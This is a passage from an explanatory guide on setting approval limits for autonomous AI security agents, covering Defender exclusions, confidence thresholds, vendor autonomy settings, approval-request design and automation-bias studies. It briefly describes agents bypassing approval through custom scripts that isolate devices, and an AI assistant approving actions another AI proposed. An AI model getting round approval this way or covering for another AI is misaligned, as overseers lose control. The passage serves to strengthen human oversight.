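The exemption covers devices, and accounts have a separate list. If the finance laptops were exempt but the clerk's account was not, Defender could still disable her account, and she would be unable to work even though her laptop was still connected to the network.

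### Exclusions and what they miss

Customers can exclude user accounts, device groups and IP addresses from attack disruption. An administrator excluding IP addresses can enter a single address, a range or a subnet, and add a note. The note is a good place to record who asked for the exclusion and when to review it.

Microsoft recommends against exclusions because they reduce protection against serious attacks. It has a commercial interest in saying so, since it sells automatic protection, but the advice has a good argument behind it. An attacker can still use an excluded administrator account after Defender has contained the others. In the attack on the educational institution, the intruder came back with privileged accounts that Defender hadn't contained, and excluding an administrator account would ensure that at least one was available. Alerts still arrive despite an exclusion, so it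 is more reasonable if somebody is available to act on them at night.

Customers can set exceptions to attack disruption themselves, but to turn it off altogether they have to open a support case with Microsoft and explain why. They then still receive the alerts, but Defender takes no automated actions.

Exclusions also don't apply to every automatic response. A customer's team can write custom detection rules, which are searches that can trigger a response when they find a match. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* says that exclusions for Active Directory accounts don't apply to these responses. Suppose a company excludes its finance director's account, and an analyst later writes a rule that disables any account signing in from two continents within an hour. If the director flies home and a phone reconnects through a foreign network, the rule disables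 the account despite the exclusion. To prevent this, the analyst has to write the exemption into the rule.

The gap may become more important because Microsoft said in November 2026 that customers could use their own detections to trigger shielding plans or attack disruption actions. A rule that an analyst had just written could then start the same kind of response as a detector that Microsoft had tested for months.

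"Isolation exclusions" list the programs and network addresses that an isolated device may still use. They don't exempt a device from isolation. trackr.live quotes Microsoft's guidance that automatic isolation follows these exclusions. If an administrator wrote a broad exclusion years ago so that support staff could reach laptops they had isolated by hand, it would also apply when Defender isolates a laptop automatically, and could leave the attacker a connection out of the laptop.

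### What the 99% figure measures

Microsoft defends acting without approval mainly on the grounds of accuracy. Microsoft says that Defender maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions, based on production data, and defines confidence as the precision of its detectors. Precision is the share of detections that concern a real attack:

precision = correct detections / (correct detections + false detections)

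If each detection leads to one action, about ten of every 1,000 actions are wrong at 99% precision. Microsoft says Defender disrupts about 68,000 attacks a month. If that figure includes mistaken disruptions, a 1% error rate would mean about 680 mistakes a month across all customers. The real number could be lower, since Microsoft claims "over 99%" precision, or higher, since one disruption can involve several accounts and devices.

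Microsoft sets the standard, runs the detectors and decides which detections were correct. It tests new detectors without letting them act, releases them gradually and has experts review the results, which should help. But it also uses machine learning outputs and correlation between its products to classify detections as true or false. If this kind of evidence caused Defender to contain an account wrongly, it might also lead Microsoft to count the containment as correct. Expert review should catch some of these cases, but Microsoft doesn't say how many detections its experts examine.

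Precision also differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless activity that a detector wrongly flags. If ten of 1,000 actions were mistakes, one action in a hundred was wrong, but across ten million harmless events the false-positive rate would be one in a million. Both figures are calculated from the same mistakes, and a vendor could truthfully quote either.

An average across all customers may not hold for any one of them. Suppose Defender takes 1,000 actions at companies with many attacks, and 990 are correct and ten are mistakes, for a precision of 99%. Another set of companies has just as much harmless activity for Defender to misclassify, but a tenth as many real attacks. There, Defender would take about 99 correct actions and make the same ten mistakes, for a precision of 91%. Similarly, trackr.live warns that the number of false positives depends on the activity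 in each tenant, which Microsoft can't guarantee.

Customers can check their own results, but most will have too few cases to learn much. A system with 99% precision would get 20 containments in a row right about 82% of the time, and one with 90% precision would do so about 12% of the time. Getting 20 right in a row is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a much worse system.

Under the cost rule, 99% certainty justifies acting immediately unless wrong containment costs more than 99 times as much as waiting for an analyst. Containing a machine that controls a production line might fail this test, if stopping the line costs $1 million and the expected loss from a short wait is $5,000. The 99% figure doesn't reflect such costs, because every mistake counts equally, whether it stops a production line or interrupts an intern's work for an afternoon.

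The figure also concerns whether an attack is real, and Defender can be right about that and still choose a poor response. For example, it might correctly identify a compromised account and act against the whole account when containing one laptop would have been enough. Predictive actions are less certain still, because Defender also has to be right about where the attacker will go next. Microsoft says that vulnerability shielding uses "the same confidence and technology" as attack disruption, but being 99% certain that an attack is under way doesn't mean Defender can predict its next step with the same certainty.

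### When Microsoft's staff approve the action

Some customers also pay Microsoft's analysts to respond for them through Defender Experts MDR (formerly Defender Experts for XDR). A human analyst decides on each action, but can take an employee's laptop offline at 02:20 without approval from anyone at the employee's company.

The customer authorizes Microsoft's experts to act by granting them roles. Microsoft's *Managed detection and response* says that the experts can carry out response actions on the customer's behalf if they have the recommended Security Operator access. *Understanding managed response* lists these actions: isolating and reconnecting devices, stopping and quarantining files, restricting which applications run, disabling and enabling users, and deleting emails in a way that allows recovery.

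Customers can exclude particular devices and users from this service, but they can't limit it by type of action. For example, a company can't let Microsoft's analysts quarantine files on its laptops but forbid them to isolate the laptops. For excluded devices and users, the analysts notify the customer and recommend what to do. For supported products from other vendors, they also only make recommendations. If a customer uses another company's identity system, its own staff must disable compromised accounts, even at night, which may surprise a customer that thought it had bought a complete response service.

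Managed response has its own settings page for exclusions, so an administrator who has excluded an account from attack disruption should check whether Microsoft's analysts can still disable it. As of May 2026, Microsoft allowed customers to exclude users only by adding them to an Entra ID security group, and it didn't support excluding on-premises users. A company may therefore be unable to exclude some of the old service accounts it most wants to protect.

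### Taking the inventory

An inventory should have one row for each action, because one product can follow several rules. Each row records what triggers the action, who set the threshold, whether the action waits for approval, how to exempt an asset and where to find the record afterwards. For a company using the functions above, the first version might look like this:

| Action | Trigger | Who set the threshold | Does it wait? | How to exempt an asset | Where to look |
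|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file | Automated investigation finds it malicious | Microsoft | Depends on the device group's level | Change the group's level | Action Center |
| Remove a group of emails | Investigation finds a chosen type of cluster | Microsoft; the customer chooses the types | Only above 10,000 messages | Deselect the type, which affects every mailbox | Action Center |
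| Isolate a workstation | Attack disruption reaches a verdict | Microsoft | No | Set its group to "no automated response" | Action Center and the incident page |
| Disable an account | Attack disruption reaches a verdict | Microsoft | No | Exclude the user | Action Center and the identity system's audit records |
| Shield a vulnerable system | Attack disruption finds an attack under way | Microsoft | No | Exclude the device or application | List of active shields |
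| Respond to a custom detection | The customer's search finds a match | The customer | No, if the rule includes an automatic response | Edit the rule | Start from the Detection rules page |
| Isolate a device through managed response | A Microsoft analyst decides to | Microsoft's analyst | Not for the customer, if the analyst has the role | Exclude the device from managed response | Managed response panel and audit logs |

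The team can start filling in the table by writing down the level of each device group. It should then collect the separate exclusion lists for accounts, addresses, vulnerability shielding and managed response. Somebody should check every critical asset against all the lists, because a payroll server may be in an exempt device group while the account that runs its software isn't on any list.

The team can next check the rules that the company wrote itself. The Detection rules page shows custom detections and analytics rules together, and the team can open each one to see whether it triggers a response. The team should also check SOAR playbooks and scripts outside the security department. Microsoft warns about scripts that check whether every current employee has an enabled account. Such a script could re-enable the clerk's account ten minutes after Defender disabled it, and the attacker could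 sign in again.

Some critical devices may have had restrictions since they joined Defender. Microsoft's Selective Response Actions feature lets customers choose which remote actions can run on a high-value system, and they can't change that choice after deployment. The inventory should list these devices separately, since the ordinary settings pages may not show why an action fails on them.

The settings show what should happen, so the team then needs to compare them with what has happened. Defender's Action Center keeps a history of remediation and disruption actions. For account actions, Microsoft's *MC1461704*, an August 2026 notice to administrators, also points to the audit records of the system that holds the account. The DisruptionAndResponseEvents log table, introduced in preview in July 2025, records attack disruption's actions and the connections it blocked. An analyst can search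 this table for past actions and match each one to a row in the inventory. If an action has no matching row, the team has missed a mechanism. A row with no actions may mean that no attack has triggered the mechanism or that a required sensor is missing.

Two convenient places to look can mislead. When other software retrieves incidents from Defender, a title ending in "(attack disruption)" means that Defender is likely to disrupt the incident, but doesn't prove that it acted. The incident page has a tab showing the current status of actions, but when Microsoft introduced it in April 2026, the tab covered user containment and two kinds of predictive hardening, so an analyst looking there for an isolated laptop could have found nothing.

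The finished table needs a date and an owner. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Microsoft added predictive shielding, automatic isolation and vulnerability shielding to Defender, so a table made at the start of that period would not have included any of them. The owner can check Microsoft's monthly release notes for new automatic actions, add a row for each, and find out whether the action is already on.

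## Setting limits by action, asset, confidence and time

Once a security team knows which actions already run without approval, it can decide which ones should. A limit such as "the agent may isolate staff laptops at night if it is at least 80% confident of an attack" combines an action, a type of asset, a time of day and a confidence score. Limits can also depend on the category of alert and on how easily somebody can undo the action. Each of these conditions relies on information that may be wrong, so the team needs to know how each one can fail.

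### What a limit can depend on

The type of action is the most dependable condition, because the software can identify each command before sending it. An agent without permission to delete email can't delete any, however badly it misjudges an alert. The weakness is that several commands can have the same effect. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage actions* says Cortex XSIAM customers can register scripts, commands and AI prompts as custom actions. If a team requires approval for isolating a device but doesn't require it for a clean-up script that also isolates devices, the agent could run the script without approval.

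Companies usually record an asset's importance in a label, which goes out of date when somebody changes jobs or reuses an old computer. The harm from a missing label depends on the default. An example workflow from CrowdStrike (2023) contains devices automatically unless they have a "VIP" tag, so a forgotten tag could cut off an executive's laptop without approval. *Leverage The Power of Autonomous Response*, from the security vendor AgileBlue, describes the opposite default. Every device starts on manual response until the customer gives it another tag, so a forgotten tag leaves an infected laptop online until a person acts. A company can reasonably use both defaults, since AgileBlue's suits a payroll server better and CrowdStrike's suits an office laptop better.

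Alert categories let a team treat ransomware differently from a reported phishing email. VentureBeat advises teams to list the categories in which agents may act alone and those that need human review regardless of the confidence score. But the category is part of the agent's diagnosis, so an agent that mistakes a data migration for ransomware will also apply the ransomware rule. The category can also change during an intrusion. The payments clerk's case began as a suspicious login, and five minutes later it involved a script on her laptop.

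A confidence threshold reduces wrong actions but delays the response to more real attacks. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* reports results for a research model that reasons step by step before giving a verdict. At a threshold where 99% of the detections the model called real attacks were real, it caught 53.0% of the real attacks in a test set of Windows detections, compared with 34.7% for a version that gave its verdict directly. Even with the better model, 47% of the real attacks would not have qualified for automatic action.

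In CrowdStrike's test, the model could close 64.8% of false alarms at 98% precision, which means 2% of the alerts it closed would be real attacks. A team that let it close 1,000 alerts a month would dismiss about 20 attacks.

The reliability of a confidence score also depends on how it is produced. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind these results, found that reasoning made the usual measure of confidence less reliable. After reasoning its way to a verdict, a model almost always assigns that verdict a probability close to 1. The researchers therefore trained a separate calibrator, which reads the reasoning and estimates the chance that the verdict is correct. When they used an untrained model instead, the share of attacks caught at high confidence fell to zero. CrowdStrike (2026) now lets customers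 run agents on models from their own OpenAI and Anthropic accounts, and a score of 90% may not mean the same thing after a customer switches models.

Reversibility depends on whether the team can undo an action faster than the harm builds up. The team can quickly reconnect a laptop that an agent has disconnected. If an agent kills a suspicious process, somebody can restart the program, but the contents of its memory are lost, and they may have been the best evidence of the attack. Some actions are reversible only for a limited time, such as quarantining an email, which the team can restore until the retention period ends. If an administrator shortens that period to save storage, automatic quarantine becomes riskier, even though somebody else set the limit that allows it.

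Time-based limits use the hour as a rough guide to whether analysts are available. Triage Warden's *Agentic AI Response*, the documentation of an open-source response system, gives a sample configuration with one rule for weekdays from 09:00 to 17:00 and a looser one for every night. Neither rule covers weekend days, so the stricter default applies. Some actions that would run automatically at 20:00 on a Saturday would therefore need approval at noon, although the office is probably just as empty. On a public holiday, actions that need approval under the weekday rule would wait for analysts who are at home. Basing the limit on the staff rota, or on whether anybody is signed in to the alert queue, would avoid both problems.

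### How CrowdStrike customers turn a verdict into an action

CrowdStrike divides triage, investigation and response between products with similar names. Charlotte AI's Detection Triage attaches a confidence score to each verdict. According to CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, security teams then decide whether to escalate, close or route the detection, using their own criteria and playbooks.

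The Response Agent described in CrowdStrike's *Unleash mission-ready agents* mostly investigates. By default, CrowdStrike limits its prebuilt agents to producing information, summaries and recommendations.

Containment takes place in Charlotte Agentic SOAR, where customers build workflows that run on the Falcon Fusion engine. They choose each workflow's triggers, data, conditions, agents and actions. CrowdStrike's *Orchestrate the agentic security workforce* says they can also set each workflow's autonomy level, from human approval to fully autonomous execution. Customers can build their own agents in a related tool, AgentWorks, and choose which of those agents' actions wait for an analyst. In September 2026, CrowdStrike brought the two tools into one workspace as a public preview.

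CrowdStrike says Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions until a customer configures them, whereas Defender's attack disruption acts on assets automatically unless the customer exempts them. CrowdStrike's statement covers only Charlotte AI, so customers still need to check what their other CrowdStrike products do automatically.

A customer could build a containment workflow like this:

1. A new endpoint detection starts the workflow, which reads Charlotte AI's verdict and confidence score.
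2. If the verdict is "true positive" and the confidence is at least 90%, the workflow continues. Otherwise, it sends the detection to an analyst.
3. The workflow checks whether the device has a "VIP" tag.
4. If the device has no tag, the workflow contains it.
5. If the device has the tag, the workflow pauses and asks a person to approve, decline or escalate.

The last three steps come from CrowdStrike's 2023 example, which predates Detection Triage and responded to high- or critical-severity alerts. The approver in that example has 50 minutes to answer. CrowdStrike based this limit on its "1-10-60 rule", which gives a team one minute to detect an intrusion, ten minutes to investigate it and 60 minutes to isolate or fix the problem. But in CrowdStrike's more recent research, the average breakout time is 29 minutes, so an approver could meet the deadline and still be too late. A customer copying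 the example today should set a much shorter deadline.

Customers also need to check which steps can close an alert. In its 2025 press release, CrowdStrike described Charlotte AI as closing low-risk alerts, but under its current documentation, the customer's criteria determine whether an alert is closed. In agentic investigations, a newer feature in preview, several agents examine a detection, agree on a verdict, and then either clear the queue or escalate the case to a person. CrowdStrike doesn't explain in its announcement what permission the agents need to clear the queue, so customers should find out before turning the feature on.

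### What other platforms attach limits to

Palo Alto Networks attaches its main control to the action. Its *Agentic assistant security* says agents on the Cortex AgentiX platform can use only their assigned actions, within the permissions of the user they work for. Sensitive actions always need that user's explicit approval. This is easy to understand and hard to get wrong, but the setting for each action applies to every asset at all hours. If isolation is sensitive, the agent must ask before isolating even an intern's laptop at 03:00, and if it isn't, the setting doesn't require approval to isolate the payroll server.

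Darktrace, which looks for unusual behaviour on a company's network, says that customers can restrict automatic response to certain times, devices or events. The response can be as narrow as blocking some of a device's traffic or as broad as quarantining the device. Darktrace can also isolate a device through other vendors' products, including Defender and CrowdStrike. A company might therefore build a CrowdStrike workflow that requires approval before isolating an executive's laptop, while Darktrace can trigger the same isolation without approval. The limit is effective only if it is set in every product that can send the command.

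AgileBlue attaches limits to devices. A device's tag allows manual response only, a list of response tasks, isolation, or everything. AgileBlue's *Autonomous response* says the actions start as soon as a related case has the status "Malicious". An analyst who sets that status just to tidy the records might therefore disconnect a laptop from the network.

Triage Warden's settings cover actions, alert severities and hours, and its documentation explains what happens when they conflict. It has four autonomy levels:

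- **Assisted:** the AI makes suggestions, and a person carries out every action.
- **Supervised:** the AI carries out low-risk actions and asks about the rest.
- **Autonomous:** the AI carries out everything below critical risk, except on protected assets.
- **Full autonomous:** an emergency mode for all actions, which needs special authorisation.

A setting for a particular action takes priority, followed by settings based on the alert's severity, then the hour, and finally the default. Separate guardrails apply at every level. They forbid some actions, such as wiping a computer, and always require approval for actions on protected assets, such as domain controllers.

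In the sample configuration, isolating a device is always "assisted" and creating a ticket is always "autonomous", even in a critical incident, where the severity setting is "assisted". Both results are sensible. But if a customer set disabling an account to "autonomous" to deal with phishing faster, the stricter setting for critical incidents would never apply to that action, and the software could disable accounts in those incidents without human approval.

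The sample also sets low-severity alerts to "autonomous", and this setting takes priority over the weekday rule. Even on a Tuesday morning with every analyst at work, the software could respond to a low-severity alert with a high-risk action other than isolation.

### Writing down the reason for each limit

An autonomy matrix records each limit and the reason for it, whereas a settings page doesn't always show the reason. For each workflow, the team charts kinds of action against levels of autonomy and writes down why it made each choice.

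The matrix can use five kinds of action: reading data, making changes the agent can undo itself, sending messages outside the team, spending money or credits, and deleting anything that only a backup can restore. Its five levels of autonomy can resemble those of Mohsin and colleagues, which range from a person doing all the work to a person auditing the AI's actions afterwards. A team might let an agent read logs subject only to a later audit, but require approval before it deletes an email.

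The classification oddly counts isolating a laptop as a change, because the agent can reconnect it, but quarantining a file as a deletion, because the file comes back from a saved copy. This helps a team notice where it depends on a backup, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a mistake would do. Wrongly isolating a warehouse server would do far more harm than quarantining a harmless spreadsheet, so the reason for a limit should include the likely size of the damage.

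Each row also needs an accountable person, a note of the remaining risk and the safeguard against it, and an expiry date. For laptop isolation, the reason for the limit might be that the help desk can reconnect a laptop in ten minutes. The SOC manager could be accountable, with a review after six months, or sooner if the agent wrongly isolates two laptops in a quarter or the AI model changes.

When a row expires, the agent goes back to asking for approval. This pushes the accountable person to review the row, but it could also end overnight containment at midnight on a Saturday, when nobody is there to approve requests. A weekday morning is a better time for a row to expire.

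### A policy for 2,000 staff

Calder Foods is an invented food distributor with 2,000 staff. Its analysts watch the alert queue from 08:00 to 20:00 on working days and usually answer within five minutes. At other times, one analyst is on call and takes about 30 minutes. The company gives its response agent this policy:

| Action | Assets on which it may run alone | Confidence needed (staffed / on call) | Approver | If an analyst doesn't answer in 15 minutes |
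|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | Staff laptops | 80% / 50% | Analyst; incident lead for servers | Isolate it |
| Disable an account | Ordinary staff accounts | 90% / 70% | Analyst; incident lead for administrator and service accounts | Disable it |
| Revoke sessions | All employees' accounts | 70% / 50% | Analyst; incident lead for service accounts | Revoke them |
| Block an outside address | Any except suppliers' and banks' | 80% / 60% | Analyst; incident lead for suppliers and banks | Block it for an hour |
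| Quarantine a file | Files on staff laptops, outside system folders | 80% / 60% | Analyst; incident lead for servers | Quarantine it |
| Quarantine an email | Messages from outside the company | 90% / 70% | Analyst | Quarantine it |
| Turn off a forwarding rule | Rules that send mail outside the company | 80% / 60% | Analyst | Turn it off |
| Close an alert as harmless | Alerts about staff laptops | 98% / 98% | Analyst | Leave it open |

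Confidence means the estimated probability of a real attack, except for the last of the eight actions, where it means the estimated probability that the alert is harmless. If its confidence falls between the two thresholds during staffed hours, the agent consults an analyst. Below the lower threshold, it leaves the alert in the ordinary queue. Actions on assets not listed in the second column need approval at any confidence. If the incident lead doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the agent calls the deputy and leaves the asset alone.

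The thresholds are lower when only one analyst is on call because the wait is longer. A 50% threshold for isolating a laptop implies that a wrong isolation does as much harm as the delay. This is more cautious than the 2.4% from the earlier cost calculation, to allow for employees losing patience with the security team. Disabling an account needs more confidence than isolating a laptop because it stops the employee from working on any device. The 15-minute fallback helps if every analyst is in a meeting during hours the policy counts as staffed.

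The policy doesn't exempt executives' laptops. An intruder would probably learn more from an executive's email than from most employees', and the help desk can reconnect an executive's laptop as quickly as anybody else's.

Calder adds a rule for suspected ransomware attacks that lets the agent isolate any device at 50% confidence, at any hour. If rules conflict, a requirement for the incident lead's approval takes priority, followed by the ransomware rule and then the ordinary thresholds. Always applying the strictest rule would be simpler, but the ordinary 80% threshold for isolating a laptop during the day would then override the ransomware rule.

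### Three alerts

Suppose the payments clerk works at Calder and, at 02:17 on a Wednesday, the agent is 88% confident that somebody has taken over her account. Only the on-call analyst is available, so the lower thresholds apply. The agent revokes her sessions, disables her account, isolates her laptop and turns off the forwarding rule, all without approval.

At 14:17, the agent would still take three of these actions immediately, but it would need approval to disable the account because 88% is below the daytime threshold of 90%. If no analyst answered, it would disable the account at 14:32.

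At 11:05 on a Tuesday, the agent is 84% confident that a staff laptop in the warehouse is running malware, so it isolates the laptop. The suspicious program is a harmless update. The warehouse has used the laptop to print delivery labels since March, but the asset list still describes it as an ordinary staff device. Isolating it stops deliveries for 25 minutes.

The agent followed the policy, but the label was wrong. An approval point might not have helped, because the request would probably have shown the analyst the same label. Calder could instead require approval whenever more than ten other devices have connected to a laptop in the past day. This condition depends on recent traffic rather than the list, so it would have caught the change of use even though nobody had updated the list.

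At 03:10 on a Saturday, the agent is 92% confident that ransomware is encrypting files on a file server through an ordinary employee's account. The ransomware rule allows immediate isolation, but isolating a server requires the incident lead's approval, and that requirement takes precedence. The agent contacts the lead and disables the employee's account, but the program is already running on the server and continues to encrypt files.

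This is the wrong result for Calder. Suppose isolating the server by mistake would cost $30,000, and waiting 30 minutes during a real attack would add an average of $420,000 in damage. The cost rule then gives a threshold of 30,000 / 450,000, or about 7%. At 92% confidence, the agent should clearly isolate the server.

Calder would do better to give file servers their own row than to let the ransomware rule override the approval requirement. The new row would allow automatic isolation at 90% confidence in ransomware cases, and the server that controls refrigeration would still need the incident lead's approval. With an override, the agent could also isolate the refrigeration server, and a mistake there might spoil a warehouse full of food. Calder can find this conflict between the two rules before an attack by working through an invented alert on paper.

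### Whether to start with approval

One argument for broad automation with few exemptions is that complicated policies are hard to check. Calder's eight actions produce 64 combinations of action, asset group (ordinary or exempt), staffing and alert category (ransomware or other), not counting confidence. Each further yes-or-no condition doubles that number, and people have to keep the asset labels accurate. Intruders can also exploit an exempt account, as they can Defender's exclusions.

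*Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes an attack on a Darktrace customer whose system needed approval for every action. One device downloaded a suspicious file and then made more than 160,000 failed connections to other devices. After four quiet days, the attacker used it to try to spread to 38 devices, put a malicious file on 28 of them and eventually encrypted files from at least 40 devices. Darktrace's software recommended increasingly strong responses, but the security team didn't act in time.

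Heinemeyer argues that automatic blocking would have stopped the attack at the first download. That is plausible, though Darktrace chose the case and sells automatic blocking. Approval within a day would also have come well before the encryption, so the case is stronger evidence against approval requests with no fallback than against approval itself. Under Calder's policy, if nobody had answered within 15 minutes, the agent would have isolated the first device, provided that the device was a staff laptop and confidence was high enough.

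A company should start by requiring approval for every action because it doesn't yet know how often the agent will be wrong on its network. While every action waits for approval, a mistaken proposal wastes only an analyst's time. VentureBeat recommends beginning with work where errors are recoverable, such as phishing triage and password resets, and comparing the agent's decisions with people's for 30 days. CrowdStrike's *How to Scale SOC Automation with Falcon Fusion SOAR* advises teams to automate one familiar workflow first and preview how it runs before using it. Darktrace says many customers begin with human confirmation and switch to full autonomy within weeks.

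A few weeks may be enough to find common mistakes, but many companies will see few serious attacks in that time. The company also has less protection at night while it waits for evidence. Choosing a starting limit for each action separately makes more sense. Calder could isolate staff laptops automatically overnight from the first day, since even a fairly inaccurate agent would pass the cost test. It could require approval for disabling staff accounts at first and relax that limit if the agent does well. Disabling the payment service account could need approval indefinitely.

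Companies that require approval should make sure a person gives it. In November 2026, Darktrace released a server that lets AI assistants use its products. One of the server's tools can confirm response actions in Darktrace's product for securing companies' use of AI. Without further restrictions, an assistant might approve an action that another AI system proposed. Darktrace offers a read-only mode that hides tools for changing data, and recommends that people oversee actions that could cause disruption.

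## Designing the request for approval

An approval point protects a company only if the approver can tell in time whether an action is right. In the daytime version of the payments clerk's case, the agent at Calder Foods has to ask an analyst before it disables the clerk's account.

### Two requests for one suspension

A poor request might look like this:

> High-risk activity detected for user M. Reyes. Recommended action: remediate account. Confidence: high. Approve / Reject

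"Remediate" could mean disabling the account, resetting the password or deleting the mailbox. To find out, the analyst would have to open several other tools, and pressing "Approve" is quicker. A better request for the same suspension would contain the following:

| What the approver needs | What the request shows |
|---|---|
| Action and target | Disable the account of M. Reyes, payments clerk, on all devices |
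| Evidence for an attack | 14:12, sign-in from a country where Calder has no staff. 14:15, new rule forwarding invoices outside. 14:17, script started on her office laptop. Each entry links to the original log |
| Evidence against | She is on leave this week and may be travelling |
| Uncertainty | 88% confidence. The agent doesn't know what the script does, and she hasn't answered her phone |
| What the agent has already done | Revoked her sessions, isolated the laptop, turned off the rule. Somebody with her password can still sign in again |
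| What will stop working | Her email, and the 16:00 payment run unless her deputy takes it over |
| How to undo it | Re-enable the account, which takes about two minutes |
| Time left | Until 14:32, when the agent disables the account if nobody has answered |

Some experimental evidence supports the longer version. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 actions proposed by an agent doing office work. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of those harmful actions. Adding the exact details of the command cut this to 43.3%, and adding the original restriction and a full log cut it to 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, organized around the action's consequences, and approved 24.2%.

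Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. It is uncertain whether rearranging them helped, because the statistically adjusted result is consistent with anything from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 more. People also took longer over the fuller requests (a median of 33.2 seconds in the fourth group and 16.3 in the first), and approvals of harmless actions fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. The volunteers weren't security staff, and half the requests they saw were harmful, a share that real analysts rarely face.

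The study's main example is an agent that asks to email a file to an approved auditor. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from data the user had said not to send. Response actions can add up in the same way. Suspending one finance clerk's account is reasonable, but suspending a fifth in the same afternoon may leave nobody to pay suppliers. So the request should list what the agent has already done, including in related cases.

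A request also has to describe an action's effects rather than give a command such as "Run clean-up script 7". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Analysts also need to be able to check the evidence quickly. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a working SOC where analysts at first wouldn't accept the AI assistant's findings as text, even when the text was correct. They used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. After the researchers added screenshots of the original tools, analysts used it on 105 tickets in about two months and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of them. The paper doesn't treat this as a controlled comparison. Still, the screenshots plausibly helped, because the language model could invent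 a sentence about a log entry but couldn't produce an image.

A genuine screenshot doesn't show what the agent left out. If the agent chooses all the evidence, "evidence against" may contain only what it looked for. Calder could require the same checks in every request, such as the leave calendar and the list of planned system changes, and show "not checked" where one failed to run. The analyst may well know the missing fact. In the same SOC, which serves a university, the assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 followed one pattern, which the analysts recognised as students running an ordinary tunnelling service on their own devices.

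### Who may answer

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* separates three human roles. An operator approves individual actions, a supervisor adjusts the limits and monitors what runs automatically, and an accountable owner sets the policy and answers for the results. Approval by an operator who lacks the skill, information or time to judge a request doesn't count as oversight. By that standard, a senior executive is often a poor approver. Calder's analysts can judge whether the clerk's login was an attack, while the finance manager knows what work the clerk's absence would interrupt. The request should therefore go to an analyst and include what the manager knows.

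Calder should exclude the target of an action from the people who can approve or reject it. Otherwise, an intruder who has taken over an analyst's account could use it to reject a request to disable that account. Calder should also send the request through a channel the intruder is unlikely to control. Company chat is a bad choice if the intruder may be reading it. In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a product manager at Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, argues for cryptographic proof that a particular person approved a high-stakes action. This would make an approval harder to forge, although it wouldn't show that the person had read the request.

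Requiring two approvers makes sense when one careless or dishonest approval could do irreversible damage, such as wiping a server or disabling every administrator account. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts 10% of bad requests. If they judge independently, only 1% get past both. But if the second approver sees that the first said yes, and goes along with it in half the cases they would otherwise have rejected, 5.5% get through. The system should therefore hide the first answer until the second person has decided.

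Requiring two people to approve an action causes delay. If each independently has an 80% chance of answering within 15 minutes, both will do so only 64% of the time. For urgent containment, one person's approval should be enough to cut a system off temporarily, with a second person's approval needed to make the action permanent.

At night, nearly all of Calder's requests go to the incident lead, because the agent can act alone on ordinary laptops and accounts. Delay is also most harmful for these requests, as when ransomware was encrypting the file server at 03:10. The agent should ring the lead's phone, because an email won't wake anybody, and should call from a number set to override silent mode. The lead should be able to read the whole request and answer it on the phone. Under Calder's policy, the agent waits 15 minutes before trying the deputy, which is hard to justify. If each has a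 70% chance of answering within five minutes, ringing both at once raises the chance of an answer to 91%, provided that their chances of answering are independent. A monthly test call would show whether the 70% is realistic.

### When nobody answers

The system has to do something when the time runs out, and the right choice depends on the action:

| Response to silence | Where it fits | What can go wrong |
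|---|---|---|
| Reject the action | Wiping a laptop, permanently deleting email | The attack continues because everybody was busy |
| Act | Isolating an ordinary laptop | A mistake goes ahead without anybody having looked |
| Escalate | Isolating an important server, disabling an administrator | Each extra person adds another wait |
| Contain temporarily, then require confirmation | Blocking an address, suspending a staff account | The attacker returns when the containment ends |

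If analysts usually answer in five minutes and nobody has answered after 15, the remaining delay could be long. A longer expected delay lowers the confidence the agent needs to act, even though the lack of an answer isn't evidence about whether the attack is real. This is the best argument for letting the agent isolate a laptop at the deadline when it wasn't confident enough to do so at the start.

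If the agent acts when the analyst doesn't respond, the analyst has only a right to object. This is reasonable for a laptop, but a vendor or manager who calls it human approval is overstating the analyst's role.

Escalation only postpones the choice of what to do when nobody answers, because the last person on the list may not answer either. Under Calder's policy, the deputy is the last contact, and if the deputy doesn't answer, the agent leaves the asset alone, which has the same effect as a rejection. For the file server, temporary containment would be better. The agent could isolate the server at 03:10 and call the lead while it was offline, so that the company would lose access to the server during the wait rather than lose files. The isolation would continue only if the lead or deputy confirmed it.

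How long a temporary containment should last depends on the action. If the agent suspends the clerk's account for two hours at 02:17, the account reopens at 04:17, when the intruder still has the password and the office is still empty. An overnight suspension should last until somebody is at work, and the account should reopen only with a new password. A block on an address can usually expire after an hour, since the agent can block the address again if the traffic resumes.

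### What happens when people see the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily and to discount evidence against it. The most relevant experiment comes from Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 professional security analysts a queue of 25 emails each. Real employees had reported the emails as suspicious, and the analysts were asked to pick out the malicious ones. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email. The agent had judged all the sampled emails correctly, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue, marking one malicious email as harmless and one harmless email as malicious.

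Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. When the agent had wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54% of analysts who saw the verdict called the email malicious, compared with 48% of those without it. That difference isn't statistically significant, and Bono concludes that analysts don't simply accept the agent's verdicts that an email is malicious. But each analyst saw only one such email, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points.

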